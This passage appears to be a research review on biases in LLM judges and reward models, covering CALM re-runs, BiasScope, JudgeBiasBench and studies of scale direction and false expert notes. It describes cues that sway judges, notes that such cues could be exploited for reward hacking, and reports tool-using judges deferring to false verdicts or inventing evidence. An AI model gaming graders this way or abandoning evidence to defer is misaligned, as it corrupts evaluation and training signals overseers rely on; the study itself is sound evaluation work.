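The correction matters when judges differ in consistency. Six of the eight TDMs repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on the preference pairs, while the 2026 LLM judges repeated 91 to 98%. In eleven tests, the verdict should not change. The median TDM does better than the median 2026 LLM judge on eight of these tests by RR alone, but on only three by the excess.

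A repeated prompt is a lenient baseline, though. Clef Flash, one of the TDMs, gave the same verdict every time it received the same request, but it changed 9% of its verdicts when the researchers moved the identical text into separate fields. Part of a small excess over this baseline may therefore come from altering the prompt at all, and measuring that part would require a baseline of harmless rewordings.

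### When an excess counts as a bias

With thousands of prompts and very consistent judges, a few extra flips are enough to be statistically significant. Of the 88 combinations of a TDM and a test other than fallacy oversight, 81 had a significant excess. Lukassen and colleagues therefore call an excess a bias only if the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.05. They compute this interval by resampling the test's items 10,000 times. Of the 88 combinations, 43 meet this stricter rule.

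GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, had an excess of 15 points (interval 11 to 18) under a claimed majority, so it has a bandwagon bias. Claude Haiku 5.5 had an excess of 6 points in the position test, but its interval is 2 to 9, so the result is unclear. An unclear result is not evidence that a judge is unbiased. Solar Decide has the fewest biases of the TDMs partly because its random flips widen the intervals, which leaves seven of its twelve tests unclear.

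The 0.05 threshold is a judgment call, as the researchers say. The median 2026 LLM judge is biased in four of the twelve tests at that threshold, in six at 0.02 and in three at 0.10.

### The excess in CALM's own results

The same subtraction changes the interpretation of some of CALM's 2024 scores. The differences given here are calculated from the rates that Ye and colleagues published. GPT-4-Turbo had a CR of 0.856 on the alignment set. Its RR for compassion fade was 0.858, which leaves an excess of −0.002, so the 14% of verdicts that changed are no more than repetition would produce. Its RR for the bandwagon test was 0.638, which leaves an excess of 0.22, so most of the 36% of verdicts that changed are beyond what repetition would produce.

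These differences are rough because CALM has only one CR for the whole alignment set. The bandwagon, authority and diversity tests used 150 of its 439 items. If those items were harder to decide than the rest, the true excess would be smaller.

Both studies tested GPT-4o, so its results can be compared. Its excess stayed at 30 points for emotional tone and fell only from 14 to 12 points for citations on the worse answer. But it fell from 14 to 5 points for the irrelevant remark, from 11 to 3 for identity notes and from 13 to 3 for claimed majorities. GPT-3.5 Turbo shows similar drops for remarks and identity notes. Lukassen and colleagues ran both models at a temperature of 0 instead of 0.7, used more items for two of these tests and balanced the order of the answers. Any of these changes, or the single CR, could explain the drops, so CALM's evidence for these weaker effects was evidently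 fragile.

### Results for the LLM judges of 2026

For each group of newer judges, the table shows the lowest and highest excess, in verdicts per 100, with the number of biased judges in brackets.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five LLM judges of 2026 | Eight TDMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 37 | 21 | 1 to 6 (0) | 8 to 24 (8) |
| Claimed majority | 15 | 3 | 1 to 6 (0) | 3 to 27 (5) |
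| Model names | 10 | 6 | 1 to 6 (0) | 2 to 21 (3) |
| Emotional tone | 17 | 30 | 29 to 38 (5) | 24 to 39 (8) |
| Citation on the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 9 to 32 (3) | 8 to 18 (7) |
| Citation on the better answer | 7 | 14 | 26 to 35 (5) | 8 to 38 (7) |
| Padding on the worse answer | 16 | 2 | 0 to 3 (0) | 0 to 10 (1) |
| Padding on the better answer | 7 | 4 | 10 to 19 (5) | 2 to 14 (3) |
| Broken reasoning | 35 | 1 | 2 to 10 (1) | 1 to 12 (1) |
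| Irrelevant remark | 4 | 5 | 1 to 7 (1) | 1 to 6 (0) |
| Identity note | 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 (0) | 2 to 9 (1) |
| Neutral note | 4 | 4 | −1 to 2 (0) | 2 to 5 (0) |

Position bias has almost disappeared from newer LLM judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o both favored the answer in the first position, while the 2026 judges have an excess of at most 6 points and don't all favor the same position. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B may still have a small bias, since their intervals reach 9 and 10 points.

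Claims that a majority prefers one answer also influence newer judges much less. By the arithmetic above, CALM's Claude-3.5 had an excess of about 30 points on this test, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 6. In one reply that Lukassen and colleagues print, Sonnet 5.5 dismisses the claim by writing "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy". Unlike in CALM, the size of the claimed majority now makes some difference. Every TDM, as well as GPT-3.5 Turbo, changed more verdicts when the claimed share was 90% than when it was 60%.

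Identity notes had no more effect than the note about a software engineer, and their effect did not differ across the six groups. The small effect they had seems to come from adding a sentence. The researchers stress that this doesn't show that judges treat these groups fairly, because in real texts identity appears through names, dialect or topic.

Emotional tone is still the strongest cue. The newer LLM judges picked the better answer in a median of 97% of cases, but in only 30% after GPT-4-Turbo rewrote that answer in an emotional tone. Rewriting the worse answer this way hardly changed their accuracy. The prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in whether these judges changed their choice, so some rewrites swayed nearly every judge and others almost none. Either the items where most judges were swayed are hard for any judge, or the rewrites of those items changed more than the tone.

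GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 35 for broken reasoning may overstate how often it failed to notice the problem. The test counts an unchanged verdict as a failure to notice, but a judge that first picked the worse answer is right to keep it once the better answer has been turned into nonsense. GPT-3.5 Turbo's initial verdicts on this dataset were wrong 14% of the time, so up to 14 of its 35 points could come from such cases. GPT-6.1 Sol's initial verdicts were wrong 6% of the time, so such cases could account for up to 6 points of its excess of 7.

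The median 2026 LLM judge has an average excess of 9.7 points across the twelve tests, compared with 14.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o, so the newer judges are no less biased overall than GPT-4o. The order of the answers affects them less, but they react more strongly to citations and padding on the better answer. CALM's design mostly missed these last two effects.

### Why the placement of a cue matters

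A bias toward a cue causes wrong verdicts only when the cue is on the worse answer, and a bias against it does so only when the cue is on the better one. A benchmark that puts its cues on the worse answer will therefore detect judges that favor the cue but overstate the accuracy of judges that penalize it.

The median TDM picked the better answer in 66% of the pairs without a citation. Its accuracy rose to 81% when the worse answer had an invented citation and fell to 41% when the better answer had one. The citation made the judge less likely to pick an answer, whether that answer was better or worse. A tester who added citations only to the worse answers would wrongly conclude that they make the judge more accurate.

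The fall of 25 points is larger than the rise of 15 partly because 66% of the judge's original verdicts were right and could be lost, while only 34% were wrong and could be corrected. By rough arithmetic, the citation changed 38% of the right verdicts and 44% of the wrong ones, so the larger fall doesn't mean that a citation has more influence on the better answer.

The LLM judges of 2026 behave in the same way, with a median accuracy of 67% that rises to 89% or falls to 31%. Of the seven judges, only GPT-3.5 Turbo still shows the preference for answers with citations that CALM's description of authority bias predicts. This may also explain a puzzling result in the study of reasoning models. When Wang and colleagues attached fake authorities to wrong answers, accuracy on one preference set rose by 8 points on average. They suggest that a citation makes a model check the answer more carefully,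 but a bias against citations would also raise accuracy, without any extra checking.

It is harder to tell whether that dislike is a bias, because some of the invented sources are absurd. For an item that asks for the last step in a bird's development, the re-run used a fake quotation from a 1994 interview, in which Nelson Mandela explains that "The bird leaves its nest" is a metaphor for autonomy. A careful human reader might also distrust an answer with such a quotation. Quotations like this one swayed judges more than invented books or web addresses did. Lukassen and colleagues note that only a test with real citations could show whether judges penalize sources in general or just implausible ones.

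The other case is padding, which CALM adds to the worse answer. On that test, the newer LLM judges have an excess of 0 to 3 points and seem immune to length. When the better answer is padded instead, all five are biased, and their median accuracy falls from 97 to 85%. They are instructed to ignore length but evidently penalize wordiness. GPT-3.5 Turbo favors padded answers. Its accuracy rises from 86 to 95% when the better answer is padded and falls to 72% when the worse one is.

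In these flips, the judge chose a muddled answer over a clear but wordy one, which goes beyond a reasonable preference for concise answers. In one pair about the price of a pen, the muddled answer includes the phrase "you slash that in half, and boom, you got the mag price", while the wordy one only adds fillers such as "interestingly enough" to a clear calculation.

### Typed decision models

TDMs are attractive as judges because they are cheap. At the median, an LLM judge from 2026 costs 37 times as much per verdict as a TDM and takes six times as long, mainly because it writes an explanation. Lukassen and colleagues found the TDMs about as accurate as these judges on the original fact-related prompts and slightly less accurate on the preference pairs.

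The TDMs still have some biases that the newer LLM judges have lost. All eight have a position bias, five towards the second answer and three towards the first. A claimed majority sways five of them. Two of these five, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are built on Qwen3.8-27B, so they can be compared directly with it. The claimed majority changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance in Qwen, and 26 and 27 in the two TDMs. Something in the step from language model to TDM must have increased this bias, but the TDMs differ from Qwen in their retraining, the form of the request and the absence of an explanation, so the experiment can't identify the cause.

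The probabilities allow a test of CALM's idea that judges are easier to sway when the answers are closely matched. In most of the re-run's tests, the TDMs changed 30% of the verdicts they had originally given with a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9. This supports CALM's idea, at least for TDMs and when closeness is measured by the judge's own uncertainty. The exceptions are emotional tone and citations on the better answer. Tone changed about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and citations changed 14%.

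A cue can also change a judge's probability without changing its verdict. In the tests of position, majorities, tone and citations on the worse answer, the median TDM kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19 to 24% of the prompts. Flip counts don't include these shifts. They would matter if a developer used the probability as a reward in training, since a model could then earn a higher reward by adding the cue.

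A simple way to remove position bias is to ask the judge about each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities, so that each answer appears once in each position. This doubles the number of queries. It changed the accuracy of the eight TDMs by between −0.2 and +3.8 points, and only the largest gain was clearly more than chance.

TDMs and LLM judges also tend to fail on the same prompts. When a TDM changed its verdict on a prompt, a 2026 LLM judge changed its own in 27% of cases, compared with 10% when the TDM's verdict held. Adding a judge of the other kind therefore offers less protection than it would if the two failed independently.

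### Limits of the re-run

Lukassen and colleagues added no human checks and rely on the five students who approved CALM's rewrites. Nobody has checked the new citations or the padded versions of the better answers in the same way. The lack of new checks matters most for emotional tone, because those rewrites may also have made the better answer less clear. Separating the effects of tone and clarity would require rewrites that change only the tone, or human verdicts on the same pairs.

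Every test is a pairwise comparison, so the results don't show how biased judges are when they score single answers. The settings also varied between judges. Three of the LLM judges don't have an adjustable temperature and ran at their provider's default, and two have hidden reasoning that can't be turned off, which the researchers set to low effort. CALM's items have been public since 2024, so the newer models' training data may include some of them.

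Every item also has an answer that counts as better. Many judges in ordinary use have no such reference, for example when they rate whether an explanation would help a lay reader. A frightened or irritated tone may be a good reason to give such an explanation a lower score, so a preference that this test counts as a bias could be appropriate there.

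## BiasScope and the search for unlisted biases

Repeating CALM's tests on newer judges shows how known biases change over time, but it cannot reveal biases missing from CALM's list. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) automated the search for others. Their method uses a language model to analyze a judge's mistakes, propose biases that could explain them, and rewrite wrong answers to exploit each proposed bias. A bias counts as real if the judge then makes more mistakes.

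### The discovery loop

Lai and colleagues ran the search on seven small open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because commercial models would have cost too much. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, was the "teacher" that rewrote answers and analysed mistakes. The search started with a library of seven biases, all of which CALM also covers: length, position, authority, compassion fade, fallacy oversight, sentiment and refinement awareness. It used two sets of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, RewardBench (2,985 pairs) to find biases and JudgeBench (620 pairs) to test them.

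Each round has six steps:

1. For every RewardBench pair, the teacher rewrites the worse answer to reflect a bias drawn at random from the library. It must leave the final result unchanged.
2. The judge compares the two answers and explains its choice. Only the pairs it gets wrong go on to the next step.
3. The judge explains each wrong choice again in more detail. Lai and colleagues expect this to bring out more of the faulty reasoning. In two judges, it raised the number of biases found from 25 to 27 and from 43 to 48.
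4. The teacher reads the answers and explanations and decides whether a cognitive bias caused the mistake. If so, it names and defines the bias.
5. The teacher compares the new biases with one another and with the library, and merges those that are much alike.
6. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in every JudgeBench pair to reflect one new bias. If the judge's error rate is higher on the rewritten pairs than on the originals, the bias joins the library.

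The search stops after four rounds, or earlier if a round adds nothing.

One bias found this way is novelty bias, a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. A judge with this bias might prefer an exotic cure for hiccups to an ordinary one that works better. Another is exact match bias, a preference for answers that copy the wording of a source or reference over others that are just as good. Park and colleagues had tested and dropped a similar bias, the preference for answers that repeat the question's words.

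The search found between 14 and 48 biases per judge. On average, the rewrites raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points.

### How much the acceptance test proves

The test in step 6 accepts any rise in the error rate. For Qwen3-8B, "moral licensing" passed with an error rate of 37.1%, against 36.7% on the original pairs, a difference of two or three verdicts out of 620. The error rate on the original pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, so moral licensing might have failed in a later round. A rewrite that only shuffled verdicts at random would pass about half the time. The evidence is stronger for 12 of Qwen3-8B's 14 biases, which raised its error rate by roughly 4 to 10 points.

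The counts also overstate how many different biases there are. One of the 14 biases listed for Qwen3-8B is length bias, which was already in the initial library. Five others (accuracy, elaboration, explanation, educational and educational value bias) describe a preference for more detailed answers. "Numerical bias" is a tendency to get calculations wrong, which is a judgment error rather than a bias. The list for the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, includes both a preference for simple answers and one for complex answers. That judge was wrong on 48.6% of the original pairs, barely better than guessing, so the teacher may have been attributing random mistakes to biases.

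A rewrite can also mislead a judge for reasons unrelated to the intended bias. The teacher is much larger than the judges, so anything it rewrites may become more persuasive. Lai and colleagues checked two other explanations, but they report no control in which the teacher rephrased the same answers without adding a bias, which would measure this effect.

The teacher sometimes corrects the wrong answer by accident. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged that the two answers agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This difference of about 2 points is small compared with the average rise in errors, but larger than the rise that qualified moral licensing as a bias.

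The other explanation for the higher error rate is length. On RewardBench, the rewrites raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but they were also about a third longer than the originals. When the researchers truncated them to roughly the original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the main cause because the rate stayed above its starting point, even though most of the rise disappeared. Truncating an answer also damages it, so it's unclear from this check how much of the effect was due to length.

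In another experiment, the library started with five social biases, such as gender and racial stereotypes. After one round, the search had again found mostly preferences for length, detail and complexity. Lai and colleagues take this as a sign that social biases hardly affect judges. However, the teacher's instructions specify a "cognitive bias" and give length bias as the example, which probably steers the search towards similar biases.

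Training on the rewritten pairs gives some independent support for the discovered biases. Lai and colleagues trained two judges with DPO on ordinary preference pairs, and the judges' error rates on RewardBench rose from 14.3% to 20.6% and from 21.5% to 23.2%. When the teacher had first written the discovered biases into the worse answers, the error rates fell slightly from their pre-training levels, to 13.3% and 20.3%.

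### JudgeBench-Pro

Lai and colleagues also used the rewriting method to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. For each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, they made ten variants of the wrong answer, using ten biases first found in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They showed the resulting 6,200 pairs to a stronger judge, Qwen3-32B, in both orders and kept the 1,341 that it got wrong both times.

Four researchers then checked these pairs by hand. At least two compared the answers in each pair, and the other two settled disagreements. For open-ended questions and code, they also consulted three language models. The researchers removed 163 pairs in which both answers reached the same result, which left 1,178. Their agreement was 0.92 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. This high agreement supports the labels, but not the claim by Lai and colleagues that the check confirmed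 bias as the cause of the judge's mistakes, because the rules they describe concern whether two answers are equivalent.

Five larger models then judged both benchmarks. The table shows their error rates in percent.

| Judge | JudgeBench | JudgeBench-Pro | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 74.7 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.4 | 67.5 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.4 | 56.0 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 23.4 | 47.5 | 24.1 |
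| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 11.9 | 20.4 | 8.5 |
| Mean | 27.4 | 53.2 | 25.9 |

The paper's table shows an average error rate of 53.2% on JudgeBench-Pro, 25.9 percentage points higher than on JudgeBench. The text mistakenly gives the increase as "an average error rate of 25.9%", which can't be right if most of the judges are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### Items chosen because they fool a judge

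JudgeBench-Pro contains only the 19% of variants that misled Qwen3-32B in both orders and passed the manual check. GPT-4o's error rate of 74.7% therefore shows that such rewrites can mislead it, but doesn't measure how often they do. Estimating how often would require GPT-4o's verdicts on all 6,200 variants. Even that estimate would apply only to answers that a model had deliberately rewritten, and ordinary wrong answers may rarely have the same features.

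The selection also makes the rise in errors hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues do not describe checking that Qwen3-32B had judged the original version of each pair correctly. Some pairs may be in the benchmark only because the question is hard, and hard questions would raise every judge's error rate even if the rewrites had no effect. It would be fairer to compare each judge's errors on the 1,178 variants with its errors on the original versions of the same pairs.

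Lai and colleagues find it notable that biases from a 1.5-billion-parameter model also mislead much larger ones. But the filter kept only variants that had already misled a 32-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence of how well a typical bias carries over to larger models.

Selected items are more informative about judges used in training, because reward hacking can exploit a weakness that rarely matters elsewhere.

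### The direction of the scoring scale

BiasScope only rewrites the worse answer, so it can't find biases caused by other parts of the prompt. Three other studies from 2026 tested such biases, and none of those biases is on CoBBLEr's or CALM's list.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether a judge's score depends on which end of the scale is the good one. Seven judges scored single answers from five benchmarks using the same criteria, once on the usual scale, where 5 might mean "excellent", and once on a reversed scale, where 1 means "excellent". To compare the scores, the researchers subtracted each reversed score from 6 on a five-point scale, which turned a 1 into a 5, and from 11 on a ten-point scale.

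Each judge scored every answer a second time on the usual scale, which let Kim and colleagues calculate what is effectively the excess. It was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and above 0.02 in 30 of them.

When scoring summaries, Gemma-4-31B gave matching scores on the two scales 81% of the time, and GPT-5.4 82%. But when the scale stayed the same, Gemma repeated 98% of its scores and GPT-5.4 repeated 86%. Gemma's excess, the difference between its two rates, is therefore 0.169, four times GPT-5.4's 0.042.

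A reversed scale might also make a judge less consistent in general. Kim and colleagues checked this for GPT-4o-mini by running the reversed prompt twice. The model repeated 87% of its scores on the reversed scale and 90% on the usual one, but only 65% matched between the two scales. Inconsistency on the reversed scale therefore explains little of the difference.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from the usual and reversed scales. This brought scores closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases, but much of the benefit may come from averaging any two scores. In 20 further comparisons, mixing the scales never clearly beat both averaging two scores from the usual scale and averaging two from the reversed one.

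### Yes and no among the judge's examples

Developers often put a few worked examples in a judge's prompt. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the verdicts in these examples influence the judge's own. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether a model's answer to a question about a video matched the reference answer. The researchers used the same 200 answers from each of two datasets throughout and changed only the four examples in the prompt. Two people also judged every answer, and Claude Opus 4.7 decided the cases where they disagreed.

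On the NExT-QA dataset, this human standard accepted 56.5% of the answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Answers accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 3 no | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set A) | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 yes, 2 no (set B) | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 yes, 1 no | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With three "yes" examples, the judge's acceptance rate was 29.5 points above the human standard. On the other dataset, MSVD-QA, the difference was 19.5 points. Three "no" examples didn't cause a matching drop on either dataset. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards "yes", so "yes" examples influence it more.

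The total number of mistakes did not rise. The judge got 73 answers wrong with three yes examples, and 69 and 82 wrong with the two balanced sets. The yes examples mainly turned wrong rejections into wrong acceptances, which inflates the accuracy of the model being judged. The balanced sets produced a realistic overall acceptance rate only because the two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

The evidence is still narrow. It comes from one small judge and a single set of examples with three yes verdicts. That set also has a different mix of question types, though the researchers argue that the mix has too little effect to explain a jump this large. A cleaner test would keep the mix the same and vary only the share of yes verdicts.

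### A false verdict given to a judge with tools

After a model carries out a task on a computer, such as moving records between databases, a judge with tools can inspect the database or run tests to see whether the task succeeded. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a judge sticks to what it finds when the prompt contains a false verdict from someone else.

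Four judges each assessed tasks from five datasets three times, and the majority verdict counted. They then repeated the assessments with an added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Separate automatic checks determined whether each task had succeeded. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and dataset. In a separate test, even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about 10%.

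In the paper's main example, a model had to add 200 customer records to a database. Without a note, the judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the work with 0.99 confidence. With a note saying the work had failed, the judge found the same 200 records, wrote that it deferred to the expert, and failed the work with 0.70 confidence. These confidences are for opposite verdicts, so the change is larger than a drop from 0.99 to 0.70 suggests.

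Brown and colleagues had three language models classify the overturned verdicts. In 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, as in this one, the judge reached the right conclusion and then gave way. In the others, the judge invented evidence or stopped investigating too soon. The two Claude judges also changed more verdicts when they investigated for longer. Difficult tasks may both take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't show that investigating made the judges easier to sway.

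Whether this deference is a bias depends on how reliable such notes are. The researchers always made the note contradict the judge, so it was correct whenever the judge had been wrong. The notes led Sonnet 4.6 to reverse 18% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones. At those rates, deferring improves accuracy if the judge is wrong in more than three out of eight cases where a note contradicts it. That may well be so when the note comes from an expert, but is less likely when it comes from a cheap automatic filter.

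A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts that judges overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts they corrected from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue that judges should learn to check earlier verdicts against the evidence instead of ignoring them.

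## JudgeBiasBench and the line between bias and error

Numerical bias, one of the biases that BiasScope reported, is just a tendency to get calculations wrong. Zhou and colleagues, who released JudgeBiasBench in March 2026, argue that earlier suites also counted plain mistakes as biases. Their benchmark tests 18 judges for 12 biases.

### Two kinds of wrong verdict

For a pair of answers, let *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ stand for how well each one does the task. An ideal verdict depends on nothing else:

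*J* = *f*(*Q*₁, *Q*₂)

A real verdict may also depend on task-irrelevant attributes of the answers, such as their formatting (*Z*₁ and *Z*₂), and on the rest of the prompt, which the paper calls the context (*C*):

*J* = *f*(*Q*₁, *Q*₂, *Z*₁, *Z*₂, *C*)

A judgment bias is a systematic effect of *Z* or *C* on the verdict while *Q* stays fixed. A judgment error occurs when the judge estimates *Q* incorrectly because it lacks knowledge or reasoning ability. An error can therefore show up in a single verdict, but finding a bias requires comparing verdicts.

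The paper illustrates errors with a question about the square root of 36. The better answer is 6, and the worse one is 7, "because 7 multiplied by 7 equals 36". Neither answer has an irrelevant feature that would attract a judge, so a judge that picks 7 has made an arithmetic error. Zhou and colleagues label this example "fallacy oversight" and conclude that CALM was wrong to list fallacy oversight as a bias.

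However, the example differs from CALM's test for fallacy oversight, which Ye and colleagues define as ignoring flawed reasoning steps and looking only at whether the final result is correct. In their illustration, both answers correctly say that 3.8 is larger than 3.11, but one wrongly gives as its reason that 3.8 has fewer digits. A judge that looked only at final results would miss that flaw, but it would easily reject 7 as the square root of 36.

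The conclusion still follows from the paper's definition. Breaking an answer's reasoning lowers its quality, so *Q* isn't fixed, and a judge that keeps its verdict is not biased in this sense. But the judge doesn't necessarily lack knowledge either. It might recognize the false step if asked about it and still give it no weight when comparing answers, which fits neither category well. Asking the judge separately whether each step is valid would show how often this happens.

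Zhou and colleagues also reclassify the familiar knowledge bias of EvalBiasBench as an error, which is more debatable. In their example, the question is what "I was too shy. I just kept the ice there" means. The worse answer says that the person tried to start a conversation, which is close to the usual idiom about breaking the ice. Park and colleagues describe the bias as a preference for commonly encountered knowledge over an answer that meets the request. If a judge can interpret the odd sentence correctly but still favors the familiar reading, an irrelevant attribute has changed its verdict, which is a bias by Zhou and colleagues' definition. A single item can't show whether this happened or the judge misread the sentence.

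### Twelve biases in four groups

For each bias, Zhou and colleagues sampled 500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. How they added the cue depends on the group:

| Group | Biases | How the test adds the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites an answer |
| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | A fixed sentence says that most people prefer the worse answer, or a "wait, wait, wait" phrase precedes it |
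| Presentation | Position | The worse answer moves from second place to first |
| Diversity | Gender, race | A phrase that signals identity opens the better answer |

JudgeBiasBench covers assertiveness and sycophancy biases, which are in neither CALM nor EvalBiasBench. Assertiveness bias is a preference for confident wording ("Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9"). Sycophancy bias is a preference for answers that agree with the user or flatter them. JudgeBiasBench also brings back beauty bias, which CALM left out.

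Two of these designs limit what the scores can show. The position test detects only a preference for the first answer. A judge that favors the last answer picks the better one more often after the swap, so it looks unbiased. DeepSeek-R1 gets a good position score here, although Wang and colleagues had found that it tended to pick the last answer. The identity tests have no neutral phrase for comparison, so a judge that dislikes any irrelevant opening looks prejudiced. In the 2026 re-run of CALM, a note about a software engineer had as much effect as notes about identity.

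### Checking the edits with another model

A rewrite can accidentally make the worse answer better. In one example from Zhou and colleagues' training data, a user writes "I want to argue with you". GPT-4o was supposed to write a wrong but nicely formatted answer. Instead, it wrote a useful guide to debating, which was better than the answer people had preferred.

To remove such cases, JudgeBiasBench used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge every pair that contained a rewrite or an identity phrase. A pair stayed only if Gemini's verdict matched the original human preference. Of the 4,500 pairs in these nine tests, 3,004 remained. The loss ranged from 21% for sentiment to 42% for length.

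The filter also removes pairs with sound edits. Gemini's verdict may differ from the human label for reasons unrelated to the edit, or the cue may have swayed Gemini. The filter removed 41% of the pairs in the race test, even though adding an identity phrase leaves the rest of the answer unchanged and can hardly make it worse than its rival. Most of those removals must therefore reflect disputed labels or the phrase's effect on Gemini. If Gemini shares a bias with the judges under test, the filter removes the items that would have revealed it, and the scores understate the bias.

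Two PhD students checked 100 of the remaining rewrites. They found the intended cue in 95% and judged that 97% kept the original order of quality. This is reassuring, but the students saw the original preference label before answering, and each bias had only 12 to 16 items. The weakest results were for sycophancy, where three of 16 rewrites lacked the cue, and for beauty, where two of 16 changed which answer was better. The students did not see the pairs that Gemini had rejected, so their check can't show how many of those were sound.

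### The bias sensitivity rate

The benchmark's score is the bias sensitivity rate (BSR). With *y* for the verdict without the cue, *ŷ* for the verdict with it and *R* for the better answer,

BSR = number of items with *y* = *R* and *ŷ* ≠ *R* / number of items with *y* = *R*

If a judge gets 70 of 100 items right without the cue and 14 of those 70 wrong with it, its BSR is 14/70, or 20%. The BSR excludes the 30 items the judge got wrong without the cue, so it doesn't reward a judge for repeating a mistake, as CALM's robustness rate does. It also doesn't count mistakes the judge would have made anyway as effects of the cue, as a simple accuracy score would.

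The drawback is that each judge is scored on a different set of items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is scored on 3,777 items and JudgeLM, a small specialized judge, on 2,406. The items a weak judge gets right are probably easier, which makes its verdicts harder to overturn and its BSR lower. But JudgeLM was right only 53% of the time, so many of its correct verdicts may have been lucky guesses, which are easy to overturn. Comparing two judges on the items both got right would remove most of this problem.

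The BSR also includes chance flips. Suppose repeating an unchanged prompt flips a share *r* of a judge's verdicts. Repetition doesn't change accuracy on average, so about half of these flips go from right to wrong. A judge with accuracy *a* then has a BSR of about *r*/(2*a*) even if no cue affects it. On CALM's preference pairs, *r* was between 7 and 14%, which would give a judge that is right 84% of the time a BSR of roughly 4 to 9% without any bias. The lowest overall BSR among the 18 judges is 10.2%.

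### Scores of generative and discriminative judges

The table shows the BSR in percent for four of the eleven generative judges and two of the seven discriminative ones. Skywork V2 and Llama 3.1 RM are 8-billion-parameter reward models built on Llama 3.1. The last three rows show accuracy on the unedited items and the number of flips in each direction.

| Test | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1 | Prometheus 2 7B | Skywork V2 | Llama 3.1 RM |
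|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 11.2 | 22.5 | 51.2 | 15.5 | 38.2 |
| Authority | 28.2 | 3.1 | 10.6 | 62.5 | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| Beauty | 41.1 | 22.1 | 17.6 | 53.2 | 20.4 | 35.2 |
| Assertiveness | 35.3 | 5.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 6.3 | 20.7 |
| Sycophancy | 39.7 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 13.7 | 19.8 |
| Sentiment | 22.3 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 51.4 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| Concreteness | 45.5 | 1.7 | 10.0 | 68.6 | 7.9 | 18.9 |
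| Gender | 16.3 | 10.3 | 8.9 | 27.8 | 15.2 | 32.5 |
| Race | 21.7 | 12.7 | 13.7 | 30.1 | 21.1 | 39.3 |
| Bandwagon | 43.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 25.2 | – | – |
| Superficial reflection | 13.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Position | 52.8 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 30.8 | – | – |
| Overall BSR | 35.2 | 10.2 | 11.8 | 42.4 | 11.4 | 23.3 |
| Accuracy, unedited | 69.1 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 66.1 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| Right to wrong | 1,087 | 384 | 444 | 1,251 | 288 | 588 |
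| Wrong to right | 118 | 291 | 222 | 352 | 243 | 161 |

Accuracy on unedited items doesn't predict bias well. The two reward models, Llama 3.1 RM and Skywork V2, are equally accurate on these items, but Llama 3.1 RM has twice the BSR. Zhou and colleagues attribute Skywork V2's lower BSR to a larger and cleaner set of preference data, which is plausible, although the models also differ in other ways.

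Three specialized generative judges, Prometheus 2, Auto-J and JudgeLM, were easier to sway than Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model of similar size. Their overall scores were between 32 and 42%, compared with 27% for Qwen2.5-7B. Another specialized judge, Selene Mini, scored 24%, so specialized training doesn't always make a judge easier to sway. The paper credits reasoning with reducing bias, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini have the lowest scores among generative judges. But Kimi K2, which does not reason at length, scored 12.4%, almost the same as o4-mini's 12.3%.

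The overall scores of the two kinds of judge can't be compared directly because the tests of position, bandwagon and superficial reflection don't apply to reward models. On the nine tests they share, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average falls to 8.5%, compared with 11.4% for Skywork V2.

On average, reward models did worse than generative judges on gender (26% against 18%) and race (32% against 24%). The worst score, 55% on race, came from a reward model derived from Tulu 3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models have learned discriminatory associations. That may be true, but without a neutral phrase for comparison, the result could also mean that reward models penalize answers with an odd opening.

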